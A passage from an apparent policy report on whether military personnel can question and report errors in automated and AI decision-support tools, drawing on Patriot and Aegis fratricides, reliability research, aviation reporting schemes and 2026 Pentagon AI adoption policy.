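More people help identify a track in an Aegis engagement than in a Patriot one. Kahn and colleagues describe several qualified officers and enlisted sailors taking part, and they can identify a track by hand even while an automatic rule is running. A 1991 Navy training manual warns them that the IFF equipment may well be faulty. If a contact does not reply, they should get as many air units as possible to investigate it. This advice is useful because it tells them which part may fail and how to check it. Patriot crews, by contrast, had little training in recognising false alarms.

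However, the manual also says that if time is short and the correct reply does not come, the crew must assume the contact is an enemy. A Patriot crew that followed this rule would still have shot down the Tornado. The manual calls for sailors to train until their actions become "almost second nature", which seems similar to the drills that investigators criticised in the Army.

Aegis crews can also question the system's rules before a threat appears. When sailors choose which rules to activate, and over what area, someone can point out that the area includes a route used by friendly aircraft. Once a track is approaching the ship, the crew can question only whether the label is right and whether to fire. Kahn and colleagues do not explain who on board must approve a rule before it is activated, or how the Navy examines sailors on using the rules. Their evidence is better on how many people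 are involved than on whether a junior sailor could get a rule changed.

Certification applies to whole ships as well as to individuals. In Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025), a senior Navy official said that fleet commanders certify a ship to deploy only if it has the people, training and equipment for its mission. The official also acknowledged that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled posts at sea.

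### An Aegis cruiser shoots down its own side's jet

In November 2024 Kahn and colleagues described the Navy's approach as "a bias towards the human". In the early hours of 22 December, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Its crew had mistaken the jet for a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni rebels then attacking the carrier group. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship then fired at another F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

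Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working, and reports of the failures had not properly reached their superiors. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators' finding of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

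The investigators blamed the commanding officer most, because the information available to him, taken as a whole, pointed against firing. Breaking Defense reports that they also faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs, failing to voice concerns and relying too much on the ship's technology. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". "Forceful backup" is the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake.

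Investigators had said very similar things about Patriot. The Gettysburg case shows a weakness in relying on training to make sailors sceptical, because a general warning that IFF can fail is of little use to sailors who have not heard that it is failing at the time. The case does not prove that Navy training fails to encourage scepticism.

### Why two cases cannot isolate the cause

Patriot and Aegis crews differed in several ways besides training. Patriot's main job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which left crews very little time for discussion, and the sky was crowded with friendly aircraft. An Aegis ship has a larger team to share the work of identification. The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked equipment that might have given its crew a reason to doubt the symbol on their screen. With the same training but a good data link, the crew might have held fire.

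Accident records do not settle the question either. The USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship. Kahn and colleagues see this as a failure by people trained to be sceptical, but the manual they quote dates from three years later and may reflect lessons from the shootdown. Comparing the two systems' error rates would also require knowing how many friendly aircraft the crews of each system correctly left alone.

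Patriot's own history is better evidence that governance matters, because the same service went from forbidding the automatic mode to making it the default. But the software, the missiles and the enemy changed along with the rules. The comparison between the two systems shows at most that similar automatic functions do not determine how much a crew questions them. It cannot show how much of the difference came from training.

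### What the Army changed, and what lasted

The quickest change came from outside the Army. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriot did not fire again in that campaign. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a battery to ask permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from combat, and luckily no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority when he wrote in 2017.

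The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks, according to Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army also added oversight to the chain of command and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Instructors began teaching operators how to query the system's classification of a track. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

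Training and careers changed less. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School tried a course built on repeated practice with difficult cases, with positive results. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method. The Army's personnel system still moved people on before they had mastered the job. After a later test of Patriot, the Pentagon's chief weapons tester said Patriot needed more operator expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

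### What carries over to AI tools

Patriot in 2003 used criteria that programmers had written. Investigators could read them, see why a descending Tornado had met them, and recommend tighter ones. This is much harder to do with a machine-learning model that has misidentified a plough as a gun. Patriot could also fire by itself, which a decision-support tool cannot do. That difference matters less here because a person approved the shot that destroyed the Tornado, largely on the basis of the label on the screen.

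Some of the conditions that discouraged challenge could arise with any tool. Users may not know that one of its inputs has failed, or that testers have already found the fault they are encountering. They may have trained on generic examples that do not resemble the place where they work. Even if a tool rarely mislabels a harmless object, many of its nominations can be false alarms when nearly everything it assesses is harmless.

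Time pressure is the part of the Patriot case that applies least to AI decision-support tools. A Patriot crew that wrongly held fire might have been killed within a minute, so the Army had a serious argument for letting the system fire unless someone objected. An analyst reviewing a planned target can usually leave a doubtful nomination off the list while someone looks for a second source, so there is much less reason to let it go forward just because nobody has objected.

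## When do people in a military unit report errors and voice doubts?

Challenge and feedback depend on people speaking up, and two schools of research disagree about how well military organisations get them to. High-reliability theorists argue that a well-run organisation can handle dangerous technology for years with almost no serious accidents, partly because junior people speak up. Normal-accident theorists argue that serious accidents are bound to happen in some systems, and those who apply the theory to the military add that people hide the warnings.

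### Junior sailors who can stop the flying

The best military evidence for high-reliability theory comes from American aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) followed the USS Carl Vinson and the USS Enterprise under four captains, through training and across the Pacific. They were puzzled that the crews flew jets off a short, crowded deck with very few disasters, even though the crews were young, half the officers left each year, and almost the entire crew changed every 40 months.

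During flight operations, the researchers found something closer to a running argument among colleagues than the formal orders and salutes they had expected. The lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could suspend flying at once without asking a superior, and had a duty to do so if he saw danger. His superiors might criticise his judgement afterwards, but they did not penalise him for being wrong, and they often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summed up this kind of behaviour in the maxim "Defer to expertise", which *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists among their five recommendations. It means that the person who knows most about a problem should have the most influence over it, whatever their rank.

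Rochlin and his colleagues describe how aircraft carrier crews check the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, sailors set four engines to match the aircraft's speed and weight. A wrong setting can pull off the tailhook or let the aircraft roll over the edge. As many as a dozen people around the ship listen to the settings and react when one sounds wrong. In April 1987 the Enterprise reached its 250,000th arrested landing, or about a million settings, without a recorded setting error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced sailors estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors of this kind in twenty years.

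These figures show that the system worked, but not why. Rochlin and colleagues chose organisations that already seemed to perform well, and had no badly run carrier for comparison. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, which may not resemble the rest. Differences within the carriers suggest this too. The navigation bridge was run more formally than the flight deck, and Roberts thought that rules like the deck's would also help there. The Enterprise had also recently run aground off San Diego, perhaps partly because of an unusually demanding exercise. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue more broadly that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

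### Near misses that nuclear forces did not learn from

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 normal-accident theory that serious accidents are inevitable in the long run where a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and one failure quickly causes the next. In *The limits of safety*, Scott Sagan applied the theory to American nuclear forces in the Cold War, which were a hard test for it because they had generous funding, strict discipline and an overwhelming reason to avoid accidents. Sagan added a political condition to Perrow's two. As he summarises it in the conference abstract *Limits of safety*, people inside an organisation have interests of their own, and these limit what the organisation learns from accidents and near misses.

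Several of his cases date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. At Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, the Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of its ten test missiles, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a test scheduled before the crisis. Nobody responsible seems to have considered what Soviet intelligence might make of a launch from that base. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) also recounts this episode. On 28 October, warning officers heard that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. No explosion followed, and only then did they discover that a radar operator had loaded a test tape.

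The case most relevant to reporting took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, where officers rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them immediately on their own. This was a serious breach of the safety rules, and in the investigation that followed, people altered the evidence to hide it from higher authorities. According to Sagan, the military did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and its commands repeated accident-prone operations during a nuclear alert in 1973.

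Sagan's explanation is that leaders have good reasons to blame low-ranking operators, because doing so clears the leaders and dismissing an operator usually costs less than changing a procedure. Operators know this, so they keep quiet when they can. Strong loyalty can make the problem worse, because people take criticism as an insult. In an example from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, engineers at Sandia, an American nuclear-weapons laboratory, designed a device to prevent accidental arming and tactlessly called it a "goofproofer". Air Force officers replied that they had no "goof off" personnel.

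Poor record-keeping alone can prevent learning. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed missiles from Minot, North Dakota, to Louisiana. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* reports that the incident was missing from the responsible Air Force command's list, which contained 237 minor incidents since 2001. Nobody could explain the gap. Before 2005 the Air Force had deleted its records of minor incidents once it fixed the problem, or after two years. That rule could do damage without a cover-up, because investigators cannot find a pattern in reports that no longer exist.

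### Can both accounts be right?

The United States has never had an accidental nuclear explosion. A high-reliability theorist can credit training and safeguards for this record, while Sagan gives more credit to luck. Even so, Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as writing that the people involved did better than anyone should reasonably have expected. To settle the argument, researchers would need a full count of near misses, showing how many were caught by a safeguard and how many ended well by chance, but secrecy and fear of blame tend to distort those records.

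The two accounts describe different kinds of error, so they are easier to reconcile than the debate suggests. On a flight deck, a dozen people can hear a wrong setting, which matters within seconds and may kill someone they know. The Malmstrom officers' breach was hidden, and admitting it would have hurt them. Work with AI decision-support tools is in some ways closer to the second case. If an analyst wrongly accepts a detection, few people see her do it, and the consequences fall on strangers far away, perhaps weeks later. The carrier research is therefore good evidence that a steep hierarchy can allow challenge, but weaker evidence that a targeting cell will do so without special effort.

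### Why better teams can report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson of Harvard studied drug errors in eight hospital units. She expected the units with better leadership and relationships to have fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, she instead found higher rates of detected errors in units that rated their nurse managers more highly. She reasoned that a detected error requires both a mistake and someone willing to report it.

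Edmondson's observations on the wards supported this. In one punitive unit, a nurse who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). In the more open units, managers discussed their own mistakes with staff. She found these differences between units in the same hospital and attributed them to small work groups and their particular doctors and nurse managers. If the same is true of headquarters, two shifts using the same AI tool under the same regulations could differ greatly in what they report.

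A rise in error reports can mislead a commander. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors a month and its users report 10 per cent of them, so headquarters receives 10 reports. The developers then improve the tool, which now makes 50 errors a month. Its users, encouraged by the improvement, report 40 per cent of them, so headquarters receives 20 reports. A commander who judged the tool by its reports would withdraw the better version, because reports doubled even though errors halved. More reports can also mean more errors, so headquarters needs a separate estimate of how many errors the tool makes, for instance from experts who check a random sample of outputs.

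Eight units are too few to prove Edmondson's explanation. Her larger follow-up study, *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), covered 51 teams in a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safer taking interpersonal risks did more of the things that help a team learn, and teams that did more performed better. A team's confidence in its own ability made no clear difference to learning once she accounted for psychological safety.

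That last result is awkward for armed forces, which put great effort into building confident units. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* draws a second awkward point from the same study, that psychological safety is different from cohesion and a very cohesive group may suppress disagreement. Soldiers in a close unit may hesitate to tell a friend that he has nominated the wrong building as a target.

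### Which mistakes should a unit punish?

James Reason, a British psychologist, made the best-known case for a just culture. He argued in 1997 that the mistakes of people at the front line usually result from older problems. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, quotes his comparison of these "latent conditions" with pathogens already in the body. Poor design, clumsy automation and gaps in training can exist in an organisation for years without doing harm, until they combine with local events to cause an accident. Punishing the last person involved leaves the latent conditions in place and makes everyone else less likely to speak up.

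Reason wanted to keep punishment for some acts, since people also lose faith in a system that excuses sabotage or recklessness. One test he recommended was whether someone else with the same training might well have made the same mistake in the same situation. If so, blaming the individual achieves little. John Hawley objected to reprimanding the Patriot officer in the F/A-18 case for essentially this reason.

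With AI tools, the test has to cover both wrongly accepting the tool's output and wrongly rejecting it. Suppose an analyst rejects a target the tool nominated as a rocket launcher, but the launcher is real and fires that night. If her commander punishes her but would have excused an analyst who trusted the tool and was wrong, the rest of the cell will learn to accept the tool's output, even if the unit has an excellent written policy on honest mistakes.

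### What surveys of military personnel have found

Armed forces have collected much more data on what their people think about safety than on whether they speak up at a particular moment. *Differences in Safety Climate Between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (David Gaba and colleagues, 2003) compared staff at 15 American hospitals with naval aviators from 226 squadrons. For each of 23 similar questions put to both groups, the researchers decided which answers suggested a poor safety climate. These made up 5.6 per cent of the aviators' answers and 17.5 per cent of the hospital staff's.

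The comparison favours naval aviation, but aviators may not answer such questions carefully. In *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys*, Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2011) analysed 110,014 responses that US naval aircrew had given over ten years. Respondents increasingly gave the same answer to every question, and this was most common among those who finished fastest. The researchers suggested that some people did not believe their answers mattered, a problem the survey was itself meant to measure.

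In Britain's annual attitude survey of its regular forces, typically about nine in ten of those who have experienced bullying, harassment or discrimination say they did not make a formal complaint. The most common reasons they give are that they did not believe anything would be done and that complaining might harm their careers. Complaints about colleagues differ from reports about software, and the surveys rely on people's own accounts, not on observation of their decisions. Still, the two reasons suggest that people deciding whether to speak up may consider both whether it will achieve anything and whether it will harm them.

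A person reports a problem if the expected benefit is greater than the personal burden of reporting it. The expected benefit is the value of the change that a report could bring, multiplied by the chance that it does so. Suppose an analyst notices that a tool keeps marking irrigation pipes as rocket launchers. A correction would save her colleagues 200 hours of checking. She thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a report would lead to one, so the expected benefit is 10 hours. Writing the report, clearing it for release and answering questions would take her 15 hours, so she says nothing. If engineers had acted on earlier reports and she put the chance at 20 per cent, the expected benefit would be 40 hours and she would report the error. She would also report it at a 5 per cent chance if a simpler form cut her work to 8 hours.

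The calculation treats her colleagues' time as worth as much to her as her own, which is generous, and it leaves out the sense of duty that leads some people to report even when they end up worse off. It still shows why protection from punishment may not be enough. Confidentiality lowers C, but people who think p is zero have no practical reason to report, however safe it is.

### Five obstacles in military life

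Knowledge of AI does not follow rank. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a study of British command for the think tank RUSI, cites anecdotal evidence that the Army often steers numerate officers towards procurement and away from operations. Majors selected for staff college are frequently in the lowest quarter for numeracy. The person best placed to spot a statistical fault may therefore be a corporal or a contractor. Headquarters invite civilian experts to exercises, but often ask for their comments only after the planners have finished, when it may be too late to change the plan. Aircraft carriers partly address the gap between rank and expertise by having young officers learn from chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, but no chief will have twenty years' experience with a new AI tool.

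Soldiers must obey lawful orders, and an order to use an AI tool is normally lawful. They must refuse a clearly criminal order, but an analyst's suspicion that a blurred shape is a tractor falls far short of making an order clearly criminal. The Navy avoids this conflict on the flight deck by requiring sailors to stop when there is danger, so a sailor who halts a launch is following orders. An analyst whose only instruction is to process the day's nominations has no such order to rely on. The officers at Malmstrom used their initiative to get round a safety rule, so giving people more freedom would not by itself solve the problem.

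**Career reports.** American naval officers' promotions depend on fitness reports written by their superiors. Rochlin and colleagues found that these reports did less harm on carriers than one might expect. Officers of the same rank competed for ratings, but all of them suffered if the unit did badly, so they seldom hid information from each other. However, this shared penalty can also give them all a reason to hide problems from outsiders. The researchers called the Navy a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it was not ready until the situation was very serious. One carrier lost two weeks of preparation to budget cuts and had to finish its training during a difficult exercise. The crew coped, but at visibly greater risk. Recent changes to American complaint procedures may make people even more reluctant to report problems under their own names.

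Short postings weaken the incentive to report errors, because an officer who will leave in six months bears the burden of a report now, while her successors get most of the benefit. Newcomers also don't yet know what is normal, so they may not notice that a tool has got worse. Balis and O'Neill think military personnel move too often for teams to build trust, and suggest moving key staff less often. The carrier researchers were more positive about turnover. New arrivals questioned old routines, and people who moved between ships took lessons with them, often as "sea stories". But the ships could manage this turnover because experienced chiefs stayed in the fleet and training never stopped. Even so, many individual improvements were lost before anyone could build on them. In a unit without that continuity, an after-action review will do little good if the only people who know its findings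 move on.

Classification can make errors hard to report. To describe a tool's error properly, an analyst may have to reveal a secret image, the location it shows and the sensor that took it. Many of the people who could use the report, including some developers and allied units, may not be allowed to see it. She can leave out these details and write that the tool performs badly on snow-covered vehicles. That is enough to warn another brigade, but the developers may need the images to correct the model. Secrecy can also protect people from embarrassment. Many of the nuclear near misses that Sagan uncovered had stayed out of public view for decades, so few outsiders could ask what the military had learned from them.

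### How military aviation gathers reports

Aviation has done the most to protect people who report errors. The model is a civilian scheme that NASA has run since 1976 for the American aviation regulator. Pilots and others report their own mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. Because NASA cannot punish anyone, pilots have less reason to fear reporting to it than to the regulator.

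The US Air Force's Airman Safety Action Program lets people report their own errors and protects their identities. Naval aviation has long used anonymous forms known as "Anymouse" reports. These schemes cannot measure how often errors happen, because the people who choose to report may not be typical.

The US Air Force also separates learning from punishment after a serious crash. It first holds a safety investigation solely to prevent another accident. Investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use those statements to discipline anyone. A different board then gathers evidence for the public report and for any legal or disciplinary action. This duplicates work and keeps some of what investigators learn from bereaved families, but it lets a mechanic admit to having skipped a step without giving prosecutors evidence.

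Britain rebuilt its system after a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, just after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod Review (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the loss to decades-old design flaws and to a safety assessment that should have found them. The assessors had largely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. They left more than 40 per cent of the hazards they identified "open" and another 30 per cent "unclassified", and the people responsible for checking their work accepted it.

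Haddon-Cave's review adopted Reason's ideas about reporting and just culture and added a "questioning culture", in which people keep asking "what if?" and "can you show me?" It also called for a strong independent regulator, and in 2010 the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority. Five years later this became part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers land and sea and investigates accidents. British military aviation now has a common system for reporting safety occurrences, and people can use a confidential channel if they do not trust their chain of command.

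The addition addressed a weakness that a reporting scheme cannot fix by itself. The Nimrod's assessors had identified and recorded many of the hazards, but nobody noticed how much of the document was unfinished and refused to sign it. The same could happen with an AI tool if its test report lists conditions that nobody has examined and the unit treats the report's existence as proof that the tool is safe.

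### No equivalent for AI tools

No armed force appears to have announced a confidential near-miss scheme designed for AI decision-support tools. Existing schemes will pick up some of these tools' errors. For example, if a tool directs an aircraft towards a mountain and the pilot turns away in time, the pilot can report it on an existing aviation form. But if an analyst deletes a false target from her screen, her near miss may not fit any category because no aircraft was endangered.

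The aviation schemes would not be simple to copy, because aircrew have an unusually strong reason to report. A pilot who stays silent about a faulty fuel pipe may be on board when it leaks, whereas an analyst is rarely in danger from her tool's mistakes. Analysts would also face far more errors, since a pilot might have a few near misses in a year, while an image-recognition model could produce a hundred false detections in a shift, and nobody would report each one. The software could count routine rejections automatically. People would then have to write up only the errors that a count cannot explain, such as a false target that two reviewers had accepted before somebody happened to look at an older photograph.

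## What do speed, target numbers and adoption goals do to challenge?

Analysts who can report errors without fear of punishment may still stop checking a tool because checking makes their unit look slow. In an invented example, the analysts in a targeting cell work a ten-hour shift and spend ten minutes on each target nomination, so they can process 60. One night they doubt six nominations and spend an extra half hour on each, looking for a second source, so they process only 42. Two of the six turn out to be wrong, which leaves 40 approved. The commander's chart shows that output has fallen by a third, but not that the extra checks kept two buildings from being bombed by mistake.

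Mistaken challenges are easier to see than correct ones. If the analysts reject a proposed target that is really a rocket launcher and it fires that night, the mistake becomes widely known. They will seldom get confirmation that they were right to reject a family's house, because intelligence staff have little reason to study places they have decided not to attack.

A target for output can discourage checking even if nobody forbids it. This report earlier expressed the value of a check as p × d × H, the chance of an error times the chance of finding it times the harm it would do. An analyst whose superiors judge her by output has a reason to multiply this by v, the share of the prevented harm that they notice and credit to her. Suppose an output has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a check would reveal half of such errors, and the unit values the harm at 100 hours of work. The check is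 then worth an hour to the unit, which gains if it takes half an hour. But if v is one tenth, the check is worth only six minutes to the analyst, less than the time it takes her. Hours are a crude way to value a death, and many people would check out of conscience.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can draw people's effort away from one that is hard to measure. An employer may then do better with weak rewards for both.

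The effect of a target also depends on what it measures. An analyst who examines every output of a tool and rejects half of them is still using it, so her rejections count against her less under a target for AI use than under a target for approved nominations. But a target for AI use does count against an analyst who switches off an algorithm because snow has made it unreliable.

### The American strategy of January 2026

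The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set out its AI strategy in a memo that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, signed on 9 January. He told commanders to treat military AI as a race and to accept that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, but AI researchers generally use the word for how well a system does what people intend. If he meant it that way, he was asking commanders to tolerate some unwanted behaviour so that they could use AI sooner.

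The memo attaches consequences to several measures. The last column of the table is an inference about how each might affect someone who doubts a tool.

| What officials measure | Consequence | Likely effect on a doubter |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of deployment and operational cycle time in seven leading projects | Monthly reports to the deputy secretary | A pause to investigate a fault makes the project look slow |
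| Speed and impact of other AI projects | A ranking, with monthly reports | The same, with rival projects moving up |
| Use of AI systems and their effect on the mission | The main basis for future funding | Switching a tool off lowers its use; catching an error helps only if someone counts it |
| Whether exercises include AI in a meaningful way | A funding review for those that do not | Leaving out a distrusted tool could cost the exercise money |

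Hegseth did not order anyone to count rejected outputs or errors found in use, but the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office could include them in "mission impact", which he left the office to define.

He also listed testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which he promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". Some of those policies may well be useless, but an officer who wants to delay a tool because it failed a test may look much like one defending a useless requirement to superiors who have been told to be impatient with both.

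The strategy encourages feedback more than challenge. Hegseth wants operators to try new tools in the field, developers to hear from them "within days not years", and updates to follow quickly. A soldier who tells an engineer that an algorithm confuses tractors with tanks is doing what Hegseth asked for, but the strategy gives less support to a commander who refuses to use the algorithm until it is fixed.

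Pressure to adopt AI predates this memo. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Pentagon's 2022 plan for "Responsible AI" aimed to speed adoption by overcoming hesitancy. Under that plan, officials were to earn users' trust through testing and monitoring. The 2026 strategy puts much more weight on speed. Since August 2025, the digital and AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering, whom Hegseth also told to set up the Barrier Removal Board.

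### Measures of AI use

The clearest measures that apply to individuals concern GenAI.mil, a platform that gives Pentagon staff commercial chatbots, largely for office work. ExecutiveGov reported that the Navy ordered all its commands to move to the platform by 30 April 2026. *Navy Turns AI Adoption into ROI Competition*, from GovCIO Media & Research, describes the AI Efficiency Challenge that the Navy started in March. Sailors, Marines and civilians time a routine task without AI, time it again with AI, check the quality of the result and enter the time saved in a central portal. A scoreboard covers the whole department. The Navy will recognise the individuals with the greatest measurable time savings, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics.

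Suppose a briefing takes 60 minutes by hand and 20 with a chatbot, and comparing the draft with its sources takes another 25. A sailor who skips the comparison can claim a saving of 40 minutes instead of 15. The Navy's quality step should catch the errors in his draft if someone who knows the sources carries it out. If the step consists only of the sailor confirming that the draft reads well, the contest rewards him for skipping the comparison.

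The Navy's contest shows what a large military organisation finds easy to count, but it is weak evidence about targeting cells because a bad briefing usually has much smaller consequences than a bad target.

The Department of the Air Force (2026) goes further in its AI strategy by requiring supervisors with AI skills to include AI competence in job descriptions and performance evaluations. This could encourage challenge, because the skills the strategy lists include critical thinking, statistical reasoning and the ability to monitor and evaluate AI applications. An airman could, for example, earn a good evaluation by showing that a model fails at dusk. But a busy supervisor will find it easier to count completed courses and hours of use than to assess these skills.

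The same strategy provides a better route for reporting obstacles than for reporting a tool's errors. Those responsible for a mission must report "bureaucratic friction" immediately to a named centre, which can pass it up to an Air Force board and then to the Barrier Removal Board. The Air Force board is to move from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". The strategy promises feedback loops and continuous testing, but it names no equivalent office for reports of errors. A later implementation plan may name one.

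Officials already present the number of users as a success. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon's AI users had grown from about 80,000 to 1.5 million within a year. Less than half of the staff were using the tools, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). The Pentagon has not published error rates or any assessment of the quality of GenAI.mil's output, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Without that information, the growth could mean that the tools are good, that staff are following orders, or both.

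### Fewer testers and overseers

Users can challenge a tool more precisely if testers have already told them where it fails. Patriot crews in 2003 lacked that help because the Army's test findings never reached their training. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that staffing recovered to 45 by September and that the number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finished testing or cancellation. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year and improve readiness. Congress's auditors warned that undocumented faults could now reach troops, but they did not identify a case of this happening.

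The office that promotes responsible use of AI is smaller still, with only three of its ten posts filled by February 2026. Oliverio (2026) also reports, in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, that 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were incomplete. The auditors also questioned ten officials who were building AI tools and weapons. Six had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten officials cannot represent the 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon has reported, and some of their projects were at an early stage. Still, if nobody monitors a fielded tool, its users may be the only people who can notice that it has got worse.

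### New rules for complaints

Inspectors general investigate waste, fraud and abuse inside American government departments, and service members can complain to them about their own commanders. A soldier who notices that an algorithm misreads snow would normally tell an engineer. An inspector general matters when that route fails, for instance if a commander orders staff to stop recording a tool's errors.

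On 30 September 2025 Hegseth gathered hundreds of senior officers and promised them "no more anonymous complaints". Daily Herald's *As Hegseth orders changes to the Pentagon watchdog* reports that he also signed a memo telling the Pentagon's inspector general to identify people who complain. According to MeriTalk, staff must also assess each complaint's credibility within seven days and dismiss those they find not credible, including complaints filed more than a year after the event or without new evidence. They must also track people who file repetitive or frivolous complaints.

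Hegseth argued that complainers had "weaponized" the process. He had said in April that an officer under investigation cannot win promotion, take command or move to a new post until she is cleared, even if the complaint was anonymous and had no evidence (Joint Base San Antonio published the remarks). Some current and former officials agreed that people use complaints to settle scores. One told Reuters that fewer frivolous complaints would leave investigators more time for important ones (StratNews Global carried the report).

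Bakaj, a former employee of the inspector general's office, replied that Hegseth and President Trump, who also spoke at the gathering, had "chilled the ability for anybody to come forward", according to Nextgov's *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about continued inspector general independence* (2025). Democrats on the House of Representatives' oversight committee wrote to Hegseth, objecting that he had offered no evidence of weaponisation.

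Part of Hegseth's reasoning resembles just culture. In an official account published by Air University, the Air Force's centre for professional education, he says that people make honest mistakes and that these should not define a career. However, his reforms mainly protect the accused, while a just culture also has to protect people who report problems. The rules on timing and repetition could also suit AI tools badly. A pattern of wrong nominations may come to light only when somebody reviews old strikes, and a person who reports the same fault every month because nobody fixes it could look like a repeat complainant. These risks are inferred from the rules, since no public figures show whether people have reported fewer problems since the change.

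### Removing and reassigning military lawyers

Legal review works as a challenge only if the lawyer is willing to object. In 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said they could be "roadblocks to orders" from the president, according to TAG24's *Hegseth calls for "ruthless" review of US military's legal offices*. In March 2026, soon after the war with Iran began, he ordered a review of all the services' legal offices. The review covers operational law and the rules of engagement, and could move some uniformed lawyers' work to civilians, the Czech site natoaktual.cz reports.

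Hegseth's stated reason was that the offices had become bloated and kept lawyers from their most important work, advising commanders during operations. If the review puts more lawyers in targeting cells, it could strengthen challenge. But the administration has also moved dozens of military lawyers to temporary jobs outside the armed forces, such as immigration judge, and Republican lawmakers removed a provision that would have limited the practice, according to *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (Novelly, 2026).

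In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, the legal adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that he would retire nearly a year before his term ended, citing personal reasons. *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) quotes past and current senior officials who consider his exit part of a worrying pattern.

A captain reviewing targets may conclude from the dismissals that objecting is bad for her career, even if her own commander welcomes objections. Researchers would need to compare how often military lawyers advised against strikes before and after 2025 to find out whether the lawyers have become more timid, but armed forces do not publish those figures.

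### Gospel, Lavender and Unit 8200

Public accounts describe direct pressure in Israel to produce targets during a war. The Israeli military's Gospel system recommends buildings to attack, and its Lavender system scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, told the news site Ynet that intelligence staff had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the new system produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021.

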